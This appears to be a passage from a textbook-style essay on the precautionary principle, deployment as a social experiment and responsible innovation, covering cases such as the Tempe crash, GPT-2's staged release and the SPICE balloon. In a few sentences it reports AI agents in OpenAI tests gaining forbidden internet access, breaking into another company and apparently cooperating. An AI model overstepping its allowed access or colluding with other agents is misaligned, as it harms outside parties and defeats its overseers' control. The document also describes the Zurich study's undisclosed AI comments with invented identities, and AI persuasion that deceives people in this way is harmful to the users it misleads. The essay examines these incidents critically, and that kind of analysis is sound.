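In the release decision, the threshold would rise from about 0.6 per cent to about 1 per cent if waiting meant losing the whole benefit, so that it was worth 0 instead of 4. If waiting lost almost none of the benefit and was worth 9, the threshold would fall to about 0.1 per cent. So when the possible harm is a hundred times the benefit, even a delay that loses the whole benefit justifies taking only a small risk. To justify a larger one, a critic of precaution would have to show that the harm is less severe than people fear,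 or that delay could itself be disastrous, as with the epidemic.

Thierer allowed exceptions for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, so he and the defenders of the Rio Declaration disagree less about the worst dangers than they first appear to. They disagree more about who should have to produce the evidence and how often people can correct a mistake after release. His approach suits a video game, whose makers can fix most faults with an update, much better than it suits published model weights, which nobody can recall. Introducing a technology gradually can reduce both the danger and the harm caused by delay, provided that people learn from each step.

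### How common are false alarms?

If precaution often led governments to restrict harmless things, that would be a practical reason to distrust it. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner (2013) tried to find out how often this happens. For an earlier volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they considered suitable.

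Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction, most of them from a handful of critics of regulation. They then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies. If there were none, they used national reviews, and if there were none of those either, they used articles in scientific journals.

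A case counted as a false alarm if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

- **Swine flu:** in 1976 the United States began to vaccinate its whole population against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin:** in 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans.
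- **Food irradiation:** American regulators gave no new approvals for nearly twenty years, although reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat.
- **Southern corn leaf blight:** in 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the disease to destroy much of the harvest.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks. In another third, scientists had not reached a firm conclusion. Others included cases where no government had acted or where the critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

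Of the four false alarms, saccharin and food irradiation fit the usual complaint that regulators obstruct useful products. The other two were large, hurried programmes of action, and the swine flu programme shows that a precaution can itself do serious harm. Officials acted after twelve soldiers at an army base fell ill, one of whom died. The new virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths.

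One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. On Steel's approach, officials should look first for cheaper and safer remedies like this one. But the choice was not obvious, because the director of the Center for Disease Control thought it would take too long to distribute the stored vaccine once people began to fall ill. Hansen and Tickner doubt that vaccinating was wrong given what officials knew, just as insuring a house is not a mistake merely because the house never burns down.

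They conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their results support only the narrower claim that many of the cases critics of regulation had publicised as false alarms were not false alarms. Four out of 88 does not measure how often precaution goes wrong, because the list is not a representative sample of precautionary decisions. It probably contains the most notorious cases and omits ones that nobody wrote about.

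The definition also excludes much of what critics object to, and Cambridge Network published one complaint that it is too narrow. A public scare that leads to no regulation does not count as a false alarm, even though fears about the MMR vaccine led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. Nor does an expensive rule against a tiny but real risk. It is also very hard to show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one of the substances it had examined as probably not causing cancer in humans. So some cases on which "the jury is still out" may be false alarms, though nobody will ever be able to prove it.

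It is likely to be harder to judge whether a precaution was necessary for AI than for other technologies. If a company withholds a model and nothing happens, observers cannot easily tell whether the precaution worked or was never needed.

### Precaution about AI

People who argue about AI policy disagree over many of the same points. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. The report did not claim that this dilemma settles which error is worse.

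In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. This is a stronger form of precaution than Wingspread, which requires a builder to meet some standard of proof but not to convince most scientists.

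The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against such restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They thought confining powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile, since many products would share the weaknesses of the same few models. They preferred making society more resilient to accidents and misuse. In Steel's terms, they doubted that the remedy was consistent. Their argument is stronger against permanent restrictions on who may build AI than against a company delaying one release to fix a known fault.

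McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, raises a different difficulty in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026). The makers of an AI system that can suffer may be doing great harm without knowing it, but protecting a system that cannot suffer wastes resources that could help humans or animals. Some philosophers recommend precaution, because neglecting a being that suffers is much worse than being kind to a machine that does not. They would mandate protections that require fairly few resources for any system whose chance of being sentient (able to have good or bad experiences) is above some threshold. Jonathan Birch, for example, suggests acting when that chance would be "irresponsible to ignore".

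McClelland objects that nobody can tell which systems are above the threshold. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign deserves, and whether signs that work for animals apply to AI, so any estimate will have a wide margin of error. Developers could instead avoid building any system that might be conscious, but people also disagree about which systems those are. Some say they can confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, and others say they cannot.

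Turner and Hartzell pointed out a related problem in 2004. Requiring good evidence of a threat before applying the precautionary principle would exclude the uncertain cases for which people invented it, while requiring almost no evidence would make it apply to everything.

A threshold can be useful even when the estimate of risk is uncertain. In the release decision, the threshold was about 0.6 per cent. If experts' estimates of the chance of harm range from 2 to 20 per cent, every estimate is above the threshold, so the experts can still agree that the company should wait. The decision becomes difficult when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

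Further work can sometimes narrow that range. If, as assumed earlier, a system is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or never to fail, about 5,100 trials without a failure would bring the chance that it is unsafe below 0.6 per cent. McClelland doubts that any experiment could do the same for consciousness, because science has made so little progress in explaining it. The ordinary dangers of a learning system fall in between, because more testing helps with some failures much more than with others.

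McClelland proposes that developers avoid building systems with states that would feel good or bad if the systems were conscious. A system can suffer only if it has such states, and he thinks researchers can investigate them without first explaining consciousness. He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. Their eyes cannot distinguish colours, so they do not, whether or not they are conscious. He admits that his proposal could mean giving up advanced AI if it turns out to need such states, but he leaves it to critics to show that it does.

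Builders can use the same method for other dangers by choosing a trigger that people can observe. Some AI companies add safeguards once they cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, but they still have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to rule it out. A simpler rule would be to stop a test whenever an agent gains forbidden access to the internet. A team at OpenAI saw this happen in late May 2026, and the rule would have required them to stop the test without estimating how likely a serious break-in was. The rule would also stop some harmless tests, but restarting a test is usually a minor inconvenience compared with a break-in at another company.

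## Deployment as an experiment on the public

The makers of a technology can watch only for dangers that someone has thought of. Many effects appear only after large numbers of people have used the technology, so its makers cannot learn about them without releasing it. Every such release is partly a test on the people who encounter the technology, whether or not anyone has asked for their consent.

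### The control dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what philosophers call the control dilemma. While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily but do not know how it will affect society. Once the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Hardly anyone depended on CFCs at first, but whole industries relied on them by the time scientists found the hole in the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, so a late correction can succeed, but the CFCs already in the air take decades to break down.

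Responsible innovation aims, among other things, to predict a technology's effects better while the technology is still easy to change. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, thinks this is worthwhile but expects that some effects will still be surprising. Prediction can also draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios. For example, Eric Drexler described tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on Earth, and later agreed that other problems with nanotechnology deserved more attention.

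The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. Karl Popper recommended this for social reform in 1945 and called it piecemeal social engineering. Reformers would try a change in a limited part of society before extending it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that governments never have enough information to plan everything and do better by "muddling through" in small steps. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse applied these ideas to risky technologies in 1986, and Collingridge later blamed several costly technical failures on inflexibility and a lack of trial and error. Aaron Wildavsky added that preventing foreseeable risks often leaves people less able to recover from unforeseeable ones.

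### When trial and error is unacceptable

People can learn from a mistake if they notice it, if it affects only a few of them at first, and if they can recover from it. Trial and error is therefore unacceptable for serious errors that have any of these features:

- **They are irreversible.** A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, whatever it learns the next day.
- **They spread at once.** If a carmaker sends the same faulty software to a million cars overnight, it gets no warning from the first thousand.
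- **They go unnoticed.** CFCs damaged the ozone layer for decades while the refrigerators worked perfectly.

The rule about irreversible errors makes more sense if it covers only errors from which society as a whole cannot recover. If it covered every irreversible error, it would forbid almost everything, because any new car or drug may cause a death. But the narrower rule doesn't protect individuals, so trial and error also requires rules about who may be exposed to danger and on what terms.

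### Engineering as an experiment

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society, because engineers cannot fully predict the risks of what they build. They looked to medical ethics for rules for such experiments. In 2007, a European expert group complained that citizens were routinely becoming subjects of experiments "which are not called by name".

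Van de Poel limits the idea to technologies with which people have little operational experience. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a bridge of known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. People have run nuclear reactors for over fifty years, but they have stored nuclear waste for only a small fraction of the 10,000 years it may need. Companies have several years of experience with chatbots but much less with agents that work for long periods on their own.

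Medical researchers normally need the informed consent of the people they experiment on. Engineers often cannot identify everyone a project might affect, so Martin and Schinzinger proposed a form of consent by proxy. The engineer would have to publicize, in language people can understand, the information a rational person would need to decide. A group representing people with similar interests and exposure to the risk would then consent for them.

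Van de Poel finds informed consent too strict a requirement and often impossible to obtain. A sunscreen with nanoparticles mainly endangers the people who wear it, and each of them can decide whether to buy it. A reactor meltdown endangers everyone nearby, and if each of them had to consent, any one person could veto a power station that would benefit millions. Consent through representatives has the same problem if they must be unanimous, and if a majority is enough, it is closer to a vote than to consent. The information that a rational person would need in order to consent may also not exist yet.

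His last reason seems weaker than the others. People can agree to take part in something whose effects nobody knows, as the first volunteers to try a new drug do, as long as someone tells them the effects are unknown. The problems of finding everyone at risk and of each person having a veto are much harder to overcome.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel replaced the single requirement of consent with a longer list. He started from four principles of medical ethics, studied how three codes for research on human subjects apply them, and adapted the results to technology. The sixteen conditions, in simplified wording, are:

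**Non-maleficence (avoiding harm)**

1. The experimenters have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.
2. They monitor the effects and the risks, while respecting people's privacy.
3. They are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
4. They contain the risks as far as they reasonably can.
5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
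6. They keep the experiment flexible and avoid locking society into the technology.
7. They do not undermine society's resilience.

**Beneficence (doing good)**

8. It is reasonable to expect some benefit to society.
9. It is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment.

**Respect for autonomy**

10. The subjects know about the experiment.
11. Bodies with democratic legitimacy have approved it.
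12. The subjects can influence how it starts, runs and ends.
13. They can withdraw.

**Justice**

14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or gain particularly from it.
15. The dangers and benefits fall fairly on different people.
16. Any harm is reversible, or else the victims receive compensation.

Medical codes require the expected benefits of a trial to outweigh its risks. Van de Poel left this requirement out because nobody can weigh unknown risks, and asked only for a reasonable expectation of some benefit. Almost any product meets that condition because it benefits somebody, so the other conditions have to provide most of the protection.

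He intends each condition as a duty that stronger moral reasons can override, not as an item on a checklist, and experience may show that some conditions need changing. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) points out that this leaves it unclear whether any condition is essential. According to the essay, app makers are also unlikely to accept such rules. Nobody expected Apple to test the social effects of the iPhone for ten years before selling it, as a drug company might have to test a cancer treatment.

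### What the idea of an experiment adds

The philosopher Martin Peterson has disagreed with van de Poel since 2013 about treating new technologies as social experiments. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, Peterson (2017) criticises three possible motives for the idea. His doubt is reasonable, because companies would have duties to test their products, warn people of dangers and compensate the injured even if nobody had compared engineering to an experiment.

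The strongest reason to compare deployment to an experiment is that the comparison adds a duty to learn. A company can test its product, warn its customers and pay for injuries without keeping any records that would reveal an unexpected effect. Someone running an experiment has to decide beforehand what to measure, which results would end it and who will end it. The comparison also covers people a company might otherwise overlook, such as pedestrians, who are subjects of a driverless car test even if they are not the company's customers.

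Calling a careless release an experiment can also make it sound scientific. A company that releases a product and waits for complaints exposes people to risk without arranging to learn much from it. Van de Poel accepts that new technologies are experiments even when nobody plans them that way, and he intends his conditions to make those experiments deliberate and responsible.

### The death in Tempe

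On 18 March 2018 a car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on a human operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. A few months earlier Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two to one.

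The test satisfied some of van de Poel's conditions. Driverless cars might save many lives, Arizona's governor had allowed such tests, and Uber could stop its cars, as it did after the crash. But relying on one bored person in the driving seat was a poor way to contain the risk, and Herzberg could have opted out only by staying off the roads.

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, offer a way to compare possible tests, and mention the criticism of Tesla for crashes during its own tests on Californian roads. In simplified form, the value of a test a is:

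u(a) = E(information gained) − E(ethical harm) − E(cost)

E is an expected value because the team has to choose a test before knowing its results. The hard part is usually deciding how much harm a piece of information is worth. Uber could have avoided much of that difficulty in Tempe by paying a second operator, which would have reduced the danger and taught Uber at least as much about its software.

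A harder case would be a death in a trial where the company had taken every reasonable precaution. Some testing on public roads is unavoidable, since simulations cannot reproduce everything that happens there. Such testing seems easiest to defend if the car and its operators together are no more dangerous than an ordinary driver, because a pedestrian then faces no more risk than she did before. If a trial increases her risk to make future pedestrians safer, it does so without her consent.

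### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in real debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers' software posted 1,532 comments from more than 30 accounts without disclosing that AI had written them. To personalise the replies, other models inferred people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views from their earlier posts. About 43 per cent of the comments included a claim about the writer's identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a personal history.

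The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

Van de Poel's reasons for relaxing consent hardly applied here. The researchers could identify individual users well enough to profile them, and the moderators could at least have acted as proxies. The researchers could say in their defence that people who know they are arguing with a machine may respond differently, and that a propagandist would not ask for consent. Society does need to know how persuasive such systems are, but there were other ways to learn. Jaidka and Ahmed cite an earlier randomised trial in which participants debated either a person or a language model, and a model that personalised its arguments changed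 more opinions than the people did. An experiment with volunteers would have been less realistic, but that was not a good enough reason to deceive people who had not volunteered.

Chatbots that hold millions of conversations a day caused less outrage than 1,532 comments. The main difference is that chatbot users usually know they are talking to a machine. But companies often give different versions of a product to different users to see which works better, and people may not know that they are part of the comparison. If covert experiments are wrong because the subjects cannot refuse, the same objection applies to these comparisons, even if a company calls them product development.

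### Releasing a general-purpose model

A company that wants to offer a general-purpose model to the public should first learn what it can before release, such as by testing the model in isolation, inviting outside experts to attack it and letting a few of its own staff use it. These steps will not reveal everything that millions of people may do with the model, so the company will learn some things only after release. That does not excuse skipping a test it could have run beforehand.

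The company can contain the risks by first releasing a version that answers questions but cannot send messages, spend money or run programs on other people's computers. Tests before release need containment too. After the July break-in, OpenAI concluded that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access.

The company must also be able to stop the deployment. Switching off a service is technically easy, but it becomes much harder once hospitals and businesses depend on it, which is an example of the control dilemma. The company should therefore decide before release what would make it stop and who can give the order. Customers should stay resilient by keeping a way to work without the model, which the hospital gave up when it stopped looking through its chest scans by hand.

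Deliberate scaling up limits how bad a surprise can be. Suppose that people use the model n times in the first stage without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many uses, the expected number of serious failures could be as high as:

kn × 3/n = 3k

If each stage is ten times larger than all the use so far, the company should be prepared for about 30 serious failures in the next stage, however long its clean record. If each stage is only twice as large, the figure is about six. The company can accept either number if a failure means a ruined spreadsheet, but even six is far too many when a single failure could be a catastrophe, and a clean record from the previous stage cannot then justify going on to the next. The calculation also assumes that new users resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful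 if the company starts with people it trusts.

The company can most easily monitor harms that appear in its own records, though reading private conversations to find them is also harmful. Some effects will not appear in those records. If a user asks for a polite letter from a bank and sends it to a thousand pensioners, the records will contain the letter but not the fraud. The company also will not be able to tell from any single conversation if students are gradually ceasing to learn to write.

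Users can consent, since they can read a warning and close their accounts, but everyone else cannot. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's security tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has yet ruled on that claim. Van de Poel would partly replace individual consent with approval by a democratic body, but a general law permitting companies to release models is a much weaker form of approval than a decision about a particular system.

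Medical trials also need independent review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators in September. The arrangement also differs from medical review, in which an ethics committee can refuse to let a trial begin.

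The company should be able to say what good it expects the model to do and for whom. Gupta and colleagues warn that an average can hide who is harmed. They cite a study of 130 AI medical devices approved by American regulators, which found no evidence that 93 of them had been tested at more than one site. A device may work well on average but badly for patients unlike those at its test site. The effects of a general-purpose model can be even more uneven, since the company and its customers receive most of the benefit while strangers may suffer fraud or break-ins committed with its help. The company should set money aside for compensation before release, because it may not know who the victims are until much later.

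### Hosted models and published weights

Several of these conditions assume that the company keeps control of the model. It does so if it hosts the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the weights.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | The company can examine how people use it | The company depends on reports from outside |
| **Containment** | The company can restrict features and close accounts | Users can remove the restrictions |
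| **Correcting a fault** | The company can update the model for everyone | Users can keep the faulty version |
| **Stopping** | The company can switch it off | Nobody can recall every copy |

When a company publishes a model's weights, independent researchers can study the model without the company's permission, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records elsewhere. Users can also keep a version that suits them when the company changes its own. But the company cannot rely on correcting its mistakes later, so it needs better evidence before publishing. It also has to test modified versions of the model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recommends considering how a malicious person could modify the model, including by training it further.

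A company can lose control of a hosted model too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. The company could have stopped the trial only while the weights were secret.

### Iterative deployment since GPT-2

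OpenAI calls its own form of gradual introduction "iterative deployment" and traces it to GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed OpenAI and its partners to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Each stage introduced a larger model rather than expanding the number of users. Because OpenAI published the weights, it could not withdraw a version after releasing it and could only decide whether to release the next one.

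OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which announced the largest version in November, lists what the company had learned. People gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the larger model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. A program for detecting the largest model's text succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not know about every threat.

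Much of this came from researchers who set out to study the models, and the public's use of GPT-2 contributed little that anyone could measure. The release is therefore good evidence for taking time for research between steps, but weaker evidence that society learns by using each new model.

OpenAI has since changed its view of the episode. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AI to become powerful in a sudden jump. An earlier version called the caution "disproportionate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI now expects progress to be continuous, so that people learn from each model how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who used to lead its policy research, objects that releasing GPT-2 gradually was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's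 *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He says many safety experts valued the caution, given what people knew at the time.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Brundage has the better argument about 2019, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the feared harm never occurs, and this one caused a delay of only nine months.

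Altman defends the present policy of gradual release by arguing that society needs time to understand and adapt to each new level of AI. He has a point, because a company that improved its models in secret would eventually confront the public with a much larger change. Releasing a weaker model first lets schools rethink homework and security teams fix weaknesses that a stronger model could exploit. Small steps are probably safer than large ones for faults in hosted models that are frequent, visible and correctable.

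Iterative deployment does not necessarily let society learn safely. What people learn from one model may not apply to the next, and OpenAI describes such lessons as useful but not definitive. Years of public use had not prepared the company for its agents' cooperation in July 2026. Iterative deployment also cannot deal with a harm whose first occurrence would be a disaster. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for ordinary release, and suggests limiting them to trusted users or releasing only tools that the models have developed.

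Learning also has to keep up with the releases. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. If a company releases a new model before researchers have finished studying the last one, it cannot use their findings, even if each step is small. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Even if every company moves in small steps, the public has to adapt to all of their models at once.

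## Responsible innovation and what it changed in research practice

When a company learns about a technology by releasing it, it has already made most of the important design choices. Responsible innovation is an attempt to start learning earlier, during research. Researchers and funders who practise it try to anticipate the effects of their work, examine their own aims, involve outsiders and change course in response. Public funders in Britain and the European Union took up the idea in the early 2010s, and there is now some evidence about whether it changes what researchers do.

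### The four dimensions

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) sets out the best-known version, which was designed for the UK's public research funders. It has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The team that built the hypothetical program for sorting chest scans could have practised all four.

Anticipation means working through what might happen if the research succeeds, including uses that nobody intends. Before collecting any data, the team could have spent a day writing short stories about a hospital that buys the program. In one story the hospital uses an unfamiliar scanner, and in another a manager ends the night staff's own checks because the program seems good enough without them. The stories are useful even if nobody knows how likely they are, because each gives the team something to check.

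Reflexivity means researchers examine their own assumptions and motives. The team might have asked why it had decided that blurry scans did not count, or whether the hospital needed a sorting program more than it needed another doctor. People find it hard to question their own habits, so some laboratories invite a social scientist or philosopher to help them do it during the research.

The third dimension, inclusion, means involving people from outside the laboratory while they can still influence the design. A night nurse could have quickly told the data engineer about the portable scanner. Laboratories can also hold discussions with members of the public or put patients on a steering committee.

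Responsiveness is the ability and willingness to act on what the other three reveal. The team would have gone back for the blurry scans and put the confidence score on the screen. This takes money and time, so it depends on the funder as much as on the researchers. A laboratory that has promised its funder a finished program by June may listen to the nurse and still change nothing.

The dimensions can also conflict. Stilgoe and colleagues warn that although anticipation can encourage more people to take part, scientists may resist this to protect their autonomy or existing plans.

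René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, had offered a different definition in 2011. In his definition, quoted in *Synthesizing an implementation framework for responsible research and innovation* (2019), innovators and other members of society become "mutually responsive to each other" and together consider whether research and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Von Schomberg therefore set standards for the result, while Stilgoe and colleagues mostly described how to do the work. His definition gives people grounds to object to a harmful product even if a laboratory developed it carefully and consulted widely. But people often disagree about what is desirable, and then they still need a fair procedure for deciding.

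### How it differs from compliance and risk assessment

In Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020, applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, they had to write an ethics annex only if they declared an issue, although expert reviewers could also raise issues. In the United States, institutional review boards protect research participants, but Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, point out that under federal policy these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project that studies an algorithm and has no human subjects may therefore get no ethical review.

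Risk assessors estimate how likely a project is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, but they usually take the project's purpose for granted. People who practise responsible innovation also ask whether the project is worth doing, who decided that it was, and what else might meet the same need. A British geoengineering project showed how much difference these questions can make even when an outdoor test is legal and physically almost harmless.

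### The SPICE balloon

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting particles that reflect sunlight into the stratosphere. The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project, or SPICE, was set up to study whether people could do the same deliberately. Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol led researchers from four British universities, and the project received £1.6 million, mainly from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the researchers wanted to compare particles other than sulphates, test a way of delivering particles, and model the effects of releasing them on a large scale.

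The delivery test was a small part of the project. A helium balloon would lift a hose to one kilometre, and the team would pump water up the hose and spray it into the air. The engineers wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind to improve their computer models of a much taller system. The test would not have released any reflective particles or affected the climate.

EPSRC nevertheless made the test conditional on a stage gate, a review that a project has to pass before it can begin its next step. In June 2011 an independent panel considered five criteria:

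1. The team had identified the risks of the test, was managing them, and they were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had explained clearly what the project was and what it was for.
4. The team had described future applications and effects, and had arranged to keep them under review.
5. The team had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

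The first two criteria covered risk assessment and compliance, and the panel was broadly satisfied with the work on both. It wanted more work on the other three, which covered the purpose of the research and what it might lead to. The funders postponed the test in September 2011.

Social scientists led by Nick Pidgeon of Cardiff University had meanwhile discussed the project with small groups of the public in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham. In *Deliberating stratospheric aerosols for climate geoengineering and the SPICE project* (2013), they reported that almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology. With only a few dozen participants, the study is weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. But it shows that a person can accept an experiment and still object to its purpose, which researchers would not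 have learned from a yes-or-no question about the hose.

Environmental groups objected to the test itself. According to a news report on the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, they wrote to Chris Huhne, the minister responsible for climate policy, arguing that the test sent the wrong message and violated an international decision against large-scale geoengineering tests. The legal argument seems weak, because the 2010 decision exempted small studies in controlled settings and the test involved only a kilometre of hose. The worry about the message is more serious, because people may feel less need to cut emissions if they believe engineers will be able to cool the planet.

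Then a patent application came to light. Scientific American's *Canceled* reports that it covered an "apparatus for transporting and dispersing solid particles into the Earth's stratosphere" by balloon or airship. The applicants included Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop where SPICE began. They had applied before the team proposed the project and had told the funders before the grant was awarded. But some team members learned the details only much later, according to The Conversation. It adds that nobody was suggesting the patent holders had acted improperly, and that their aim was to protect the idea rather than make money from it.

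Watson cancelled the test in May 2012. He called the patent application "a potentially significant conflict of interest" and cited the lack of international agreement on how to govern such research. By then, further delay would have made the test much less useful to the modellers, whose project had a fixed end date. The laboratory and computer work continued.

Hunt blamed EPSRC's delay, telling Physics World, "They've taken a very long time and we've decided we've had enough of waiting." Accounts differ on whether consultation was to come before or after the stage gate. According to Physics World, the gate opened the way to a public consultation, but a statement collected by the Science Media Centre says the project could not pass the gate until there had been enough consultation. The statement also calls the cancellation regrettable. Engineers in Hunt's position can see SPICE as a sign that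 reviewers can stop a harmless experiment by continually asking for more discussion. The environmental groups saw the hose as the first step towards a technology that nobody should use, and thought it made sense to stop the work there.

Stilgoe and colleagues developed their framework partly through working with SPICE and present the case as an example of its use, so they are not neutral judges. But they have a good argument that a conventional review would have approved the test and left questions about its purpose, ownership and eventual use until later, when more people had a stake in the answers. The framework is harder to credit with the outcome, since Watson had several reasons to cancel, and the patent could have caused the same trouble without any stage gate. The patent, which some of the scientists themselves did not know about, also exposed a gap in the framework. *Synthesizing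 an implementation framework* adds transparency to the four dimensions because people cannot have a meaningful dialogue about a project without knowing the facts.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Most research never attracts as much attention as the public controversy over the SPICE test. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, has tried to influence ordinary laboratory work from the inside. He began in the 2000s by joining an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado that worked on nanotechnology. He later ran a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, which planned twenty such studies in ten countries. Ten doctoral students were each to visit two laboratories, for about twelve weeks at a time.

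The visitor talks regularly with researchers about decisions they are in the middle of making. For each decision, they discuss what prompted it, what the researcher is considering, the alternatives and their possible consequences. Suppose a chemist is choosing a catalyst. She would normally compare price and yield. The visitor might ask what happens to the waste, but would not tell her what to choose.

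Fisher and his colleagues reported that such conversations gave researchers new ideas for making nanoparticles and led to safer laboratory practice. Encouragingly, this suggests that thinking about society need not slow the science down. But the changes they describe mostly concern how researchers did their work, and there is much less sign that anyone decided to work on something else. The evidence also comes largely from the visitors' own accounts. A visitor who has spent three months in a laboratory hopes to have made a difference, and cannot easily tell what the researchers would have done without the visit.

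### Ethics review as a condition of funding

A visitor can help only a laboratory that agrees to host her, whereas Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review reaches researchers who would not have volunteered. They cannot receive money from certain grant programmes until they complete the review, which first applied in 2020 to grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

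Applicants write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The institute uses scientific merit to choose the proposals it would like to fund. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reads those proposals, comments on the statements and, where necessary, asks for changes. The panel can advise against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

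In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about all the large proposals and 29 per cent of the smaller ones. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed and interviewed researchers. Of those who answered the survey, all were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent felt it had influenced the design of their project.

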